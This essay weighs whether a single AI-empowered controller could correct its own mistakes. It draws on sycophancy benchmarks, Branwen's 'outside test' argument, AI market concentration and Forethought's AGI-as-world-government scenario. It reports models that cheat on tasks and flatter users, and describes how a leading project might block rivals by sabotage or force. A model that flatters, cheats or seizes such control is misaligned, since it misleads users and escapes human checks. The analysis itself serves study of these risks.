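Rulers have long had trouble getting honest advice. CheatBench includes a test of flattery, in which a model estimates the chance of an uncertain event with and without knowing what the user thinks or has invested in. The score is how far the estimate moves towards the user's view, as a share of the distance it could move. If a model would normally give an event a 40% chance and the user is sure it will happen, a model with the lowest score, 9%, would estimate about 45%, and one with the highest, 35%, would estimate 61%. Grok 4.7, which cheated most overall, scored only 11%, so a model that cheats in its work doesn't necessarily flatter its user.

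Myra Cheng and colleagues found a larger problem with personal advice. The 11 models they tested approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher than those of a model that didn't flatter them.

The participants were ordinary people, and a president with a staff of experts might be harder to fool. But a president has more say over which advisers to keep. If he prefers the model that agrees with him, as the participants did, he will tend to choose one that flatters him, even if he never asks for flattery. He may also trust it more than he would a courtier, because a machine has nothing obvious to gain from flattering him.

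## Could a sole controller keep correcting its own mistakes?

Suppose later AI systems have accurate information about a whole economy, report it truthfully and do what the controller wants. The controller could still be wrong about what is worth doing, and the systems would carry out those mistakes efficiently.

Competition deals with such mistakes in two ways. It allows variety, so an idea that one organisation rejects may get a chance at another. It also provides a check on performance that the organisation doesn't control, such as whether customers keep coming back.

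### Fast plans and slow checks

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that good planning needs to be checked by an outside test. Inside large firms, managers give orders instead of trading in a market, and software solves planning problems with millions of variables. This is much faster than trial and error, but it helps only if the firm is pursuing the right goal. Bankruptcy is an outside test that no firm can avoid by argument, though it is slower and cruder than planning and doesn't show which of the firm's countless decisions caused the failure.

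Learning from final results alone takes a very long time. Branwen describes a program that learned the video game Pong by becoming more likely to repeat every move from games it had won, and less likely to repeat every move, good or bad, from games it had lost. It needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent. Programs that build a model of their surroundings and plan with it can learn far faster, though their plans will be wrong if the model is wrong. One learned to balance a pole on a cart in as few as ten attempts, while programs without such a model may not master the task in 10,000.

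Researchers at the AI company DeepMind combined the two methods when they trained 30 agents to play capture the flag, a team game, in the shooting game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned quickly from the points they earned. But an agent can earn many points and still lose the match, so the training system also replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones. The alterations changed, among other things, how much weight an agent gave to each way of earning points, so the slower feedback from wins and losses corrected the faster feedback from points.

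Branwen thinks pain does the same job for the body. People who can't feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes often injure themselves, so researchers made them gloves and socks that warned of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on.

A sole controller could create an audit office or make its divisions compete for funds, but it could overrule the result of any such test it set for itself whenever that result was inconvenient. A company, by contrast, can't overrule its customers' decision to leave.

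In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel draws on Branwen to argue that one giant firm staffed by AI copies would not inevitably absorb the economy. As the firm grew, its internal measures of success could drift away from what customers wanted, and only profit and loss would correct them. But Patel adds that the balance may shift towards larger firms, because an AI firm could copy its successful parts exactly and get feedback on them sooner.

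Human firms can't copy themselves like this, and Branwen thinks that is why the best-run company doesn't spread until it has taken over every industry. Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but the survivors don't replace them with copies of themselves. Branwen sees little sign that the average company is more efficient than it was fifty years ago, apart from gains due to new technology.

If so, the lack of bankruptcies would hurt a sole controller less than it seems. Competition seems to have improved the concrete plants Backus studied mainly by putting pressure on managers rather than by closing weak plants, and loyal machines might not need that pressure.

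Even without rivals, physical failures would also expose some mistakes, since crops fail and bridges collapse whatever the ruler believes. Mistakes that leave things working badly, such as farms producing half of what they could, would be harder to notice because there would be no separately governed country for comparison.

### Exploring from within

In July 2026 Millidge leaned towards thinking that a single controller could produce enough variety by itself. Large companies today are usually bad at starting new businesses internally, and Millidge blames much of this on conflicts of interest. Existing divisions resist a product that would take their customers, and the company is unwilling to give the founders of a new business the large ownership stakes that would motivate them. Loyal AI teams would not resist such products or need shares to motivate them. A controller with enormous computing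 power could also run many experiments at once, whereas a person usually has to give up one path to try another.

A sole controller could also avoid duplication. Suppose there are 100 possible ideas, and 100 firms each pick one at random. On average they will try only about 63 different ideas, because some firms will pick the same one. A controller could try all 100 by assigning a different idea to each of 100 teams. It could also keep a record of what had failed, so that no team repeated it.

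But some of that duplication is useful. If a good idea fails half the time because of bad luck or a poor team, a controller that tries everything once and never repeats a failure will permanently lose half of its good ideas. If three firms independently try the same good idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Millidge recognises that a controller could become trapped by its own past judgements, and suggests adding some randomness so that it occasionally returns to paths it has ruled out, which is inefficient but prevents any path from being closed permanently.

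Somebody also has to decide which ideas to try, and good new ideas often look bad. Suppose each of ten investors has a 20% chance of recognizing a particular good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single controller who is as perceptive as each investor would have only a 20% chance of backing it.

The controller could also reach the 89% by setting up ten independent evaluators and letting any one of them approve a trial. It would have to avoid requiring a majority, because the chance that at least six of the ten would approve is under 1%. Majority voting, which protects an institution from drifting aims, would therefore also block nearly all of its unusual ideas. More bad ideas get through when any one evaluator can approve a trial, but the same is true when any one investor can fund an idea.

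Millidge worries most that the evaluators would fail together. If there is a 50% chance that all ten share an assumption that rules the idea out, its chance of a trial falls to about 45%, and no number of extra evaluators can raise it above 50%. Such an assumption can be hard for a controller to discover, because its beliefs affect what it chooses to measure, and the measurements then seem to confirm those beliefs. AT&T's engineers were sure that packet switching could not work, and if they had judged every proposal in the world, nobody could have proved them wrong.

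Millidge therefore recommends evaluators that disagree about both what counts as success and how to achieve it. But evaluators with their own standards, and with resources to back projects the centre thinks foolish, begin to resemble independent organisations. The controller would have to let them diverge for long enough to learn something, then bring them back together before they split permanently. Millidge leaves open whether this can work indefinitely. A controller that valued its control above all else would probably give its evaluators less independence and learn less from them.

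DeepMind's AlphaStar shows that one system can contain a lot of useful conflict. It learned the strategy game StarCraft II, in which no plan beats every other, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that practises only against its latest self may forget how to beat older strategies, so DeepMind trained a league of agents that played each other and earlier versions of each other. Some were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, even if their strategies would have failed against other opponents. By 2019 AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked human players.

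AlphaStar is good evidence that a central designer can produce variety, but it relied on an existing outside test of success. DeepMind controlled everything about the league except what counted as winning, which was set by the rules of StarCraft. No agent could change those rules or get a loss counted as a win. Some of the variety also came from outside, since the agents began by imitating recordings of human players. A controller running an economy would have to write its own rules for what counts as success.

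### How concentrated is AI now?

Control of AI is already fairly concentrated, though no developer is dominant yet. A few American companies have the best models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all outscore the best Chinese model on one widely used index.

Their closest followers include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

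Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, and the British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

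The 3% in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test. It makes the gap sound much smaller, but it doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up.

All these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If that happened, outsiders could no longer tell from public models how far ahead the leaders were. They also couldn't find faults that the developers had missed, so the companies would lose outside testing that they now get for free.

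The leaders can also slow their followers. American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and developers are trying to prevent distillation, in which a follower trains a model on the answers of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports that these measures could extend China's lag to as much as nine months. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the American lead would have to be before they felt safe slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

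### One project or several?

Some people want to concentrate control of AI further. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, War on the Rocks). Ackerman (2026) wants to take the technology away from a few very rich men (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for more government involvement, but neither has proposed nationalisation, according to Il Foglio (*Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare*, 2026).

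Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the Western projects merged. Pooling their computing power should speed up research, but a single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and come up with fewer new ideas. Forethought doesn't estimate either effect and says it is unclear which would be larger. China might also respond by merging its own projects.

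Rivals also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and expose them. A merged project could try to replace this with formal checks, and could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Forethought points out that the project would do this as a matter of policy, not because its survival depended on it, so it could more easily stop. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

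A merger is also not inevitable, according to the paper. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

The economist Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, argues from history that central direction suits countries that are catching up, because they know what to copy and can measure their progress against the leader. At the frontier, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so it is better for many people to try different ones.

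Japan is one of Frey's main examples. Its companies coordinated closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. About two thirds of its research went into improving production methods rather than developing new products. When computing shifted from hardware to software and the internet, the same close coordination kept newcomers out, and American start-ups took the lead. Frey says antitrust action had helped the start-ups by breaking up AT&T and making IBM sell its software separately. Western Europe also grew fast while it was adopting American methods and slowed once it had adopted them.

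Copying is easier than inventing, so under almost any system growth would have slowed once a country had caught up. Frey's comparison between countries is therefore more useful evidence than the slowdowns themselves, though it rests mostly on one period in which the United States did well. Still, the rule that central direction suits copying better than inventing is discouraging for a sole controller, because it would have no rivals to copy and would always have to invent.

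Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product. Science|Business' *US and China risk technological stagnation*, an interview with Frey, suggests that Google may have held back to protect its search business. If Google had been the only AI company, the public might have waited much longer for a chatbot.

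Frey's doubts about AI itself have held up less well. He argued that language models tend to repeat the consensus of their time, so making them bigger would not produce true breakthroughs. A mathematician at Anthropic has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven for more than 150 years. Large, centrally developed models can evidently find new ideas. But mathematics, like StarCraft, has an outside test, because a proof is valid or not whatever its author thinks of it. A sole controller could probably keep making progress in mathematics and in much of engineering, where a new chip either works or doesn't. Its judgement would be least reliable about things like what people will want to buy or whether a law is doing any good.

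### How long would a lead have to last?

An AI developer today could lose its lead by decaying only a little. If it is six months ahead and its progress slows by 10% while a follower keeps the original pace, the follower will catch up in five years. If the leader instead slows by an extra 1% of its original pace each year, the follower will need ten years. Both are far shorter than the 77 years that the tenfold lead in strength lasted. An ordinary mistake could end an AI lead even sooner, as Intel's delay with one manufacturing process ended its lead in chips.

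However, a six-month lead could become much more valuable if AI sped up its own development. If capability doubled every six months, a follower six months behind would have half the leader's capability. If it doubled every month, the same follower would have 1/64 of it. The lead would still be only six months, but the leader could do a great deal in that time.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. If progress were fast enough, the project could soon have AI far more capable than people. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing similar AI by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and also considers a future in which bottlenecks slow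 AI down and competitors soon catch up.

Others could try to stop such a project before it was ready. A government could take over a company on its territory. Foreign countries could threaten war or cut off the equipment needed to make chips. These threats would be weaker against an alliance of governments that included the whole chip supply chain. Forethought also suggests rules to keep followers close behind, such as requiring the leader to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train its best one. Such rules would preserve some competition, but they have to be in force before the leader is strong enough to ignore them.

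The lead therefore has to last only until the leader can block entry, which might take months, while a large organisation usually takes years or decades to decline. Once entry is blocked, a slowdown in the leader's research would no longer help anyone overtake it.

Blocking entry is also easier than running an economy well. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and a controller could watch for both without knowing what millions of people want. It could be wasteful and wrong about most things and still block entry competently. It would be in more danger if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips. A controller that had stopped exploring might not know the method existed, and would keep watching the large data centres.
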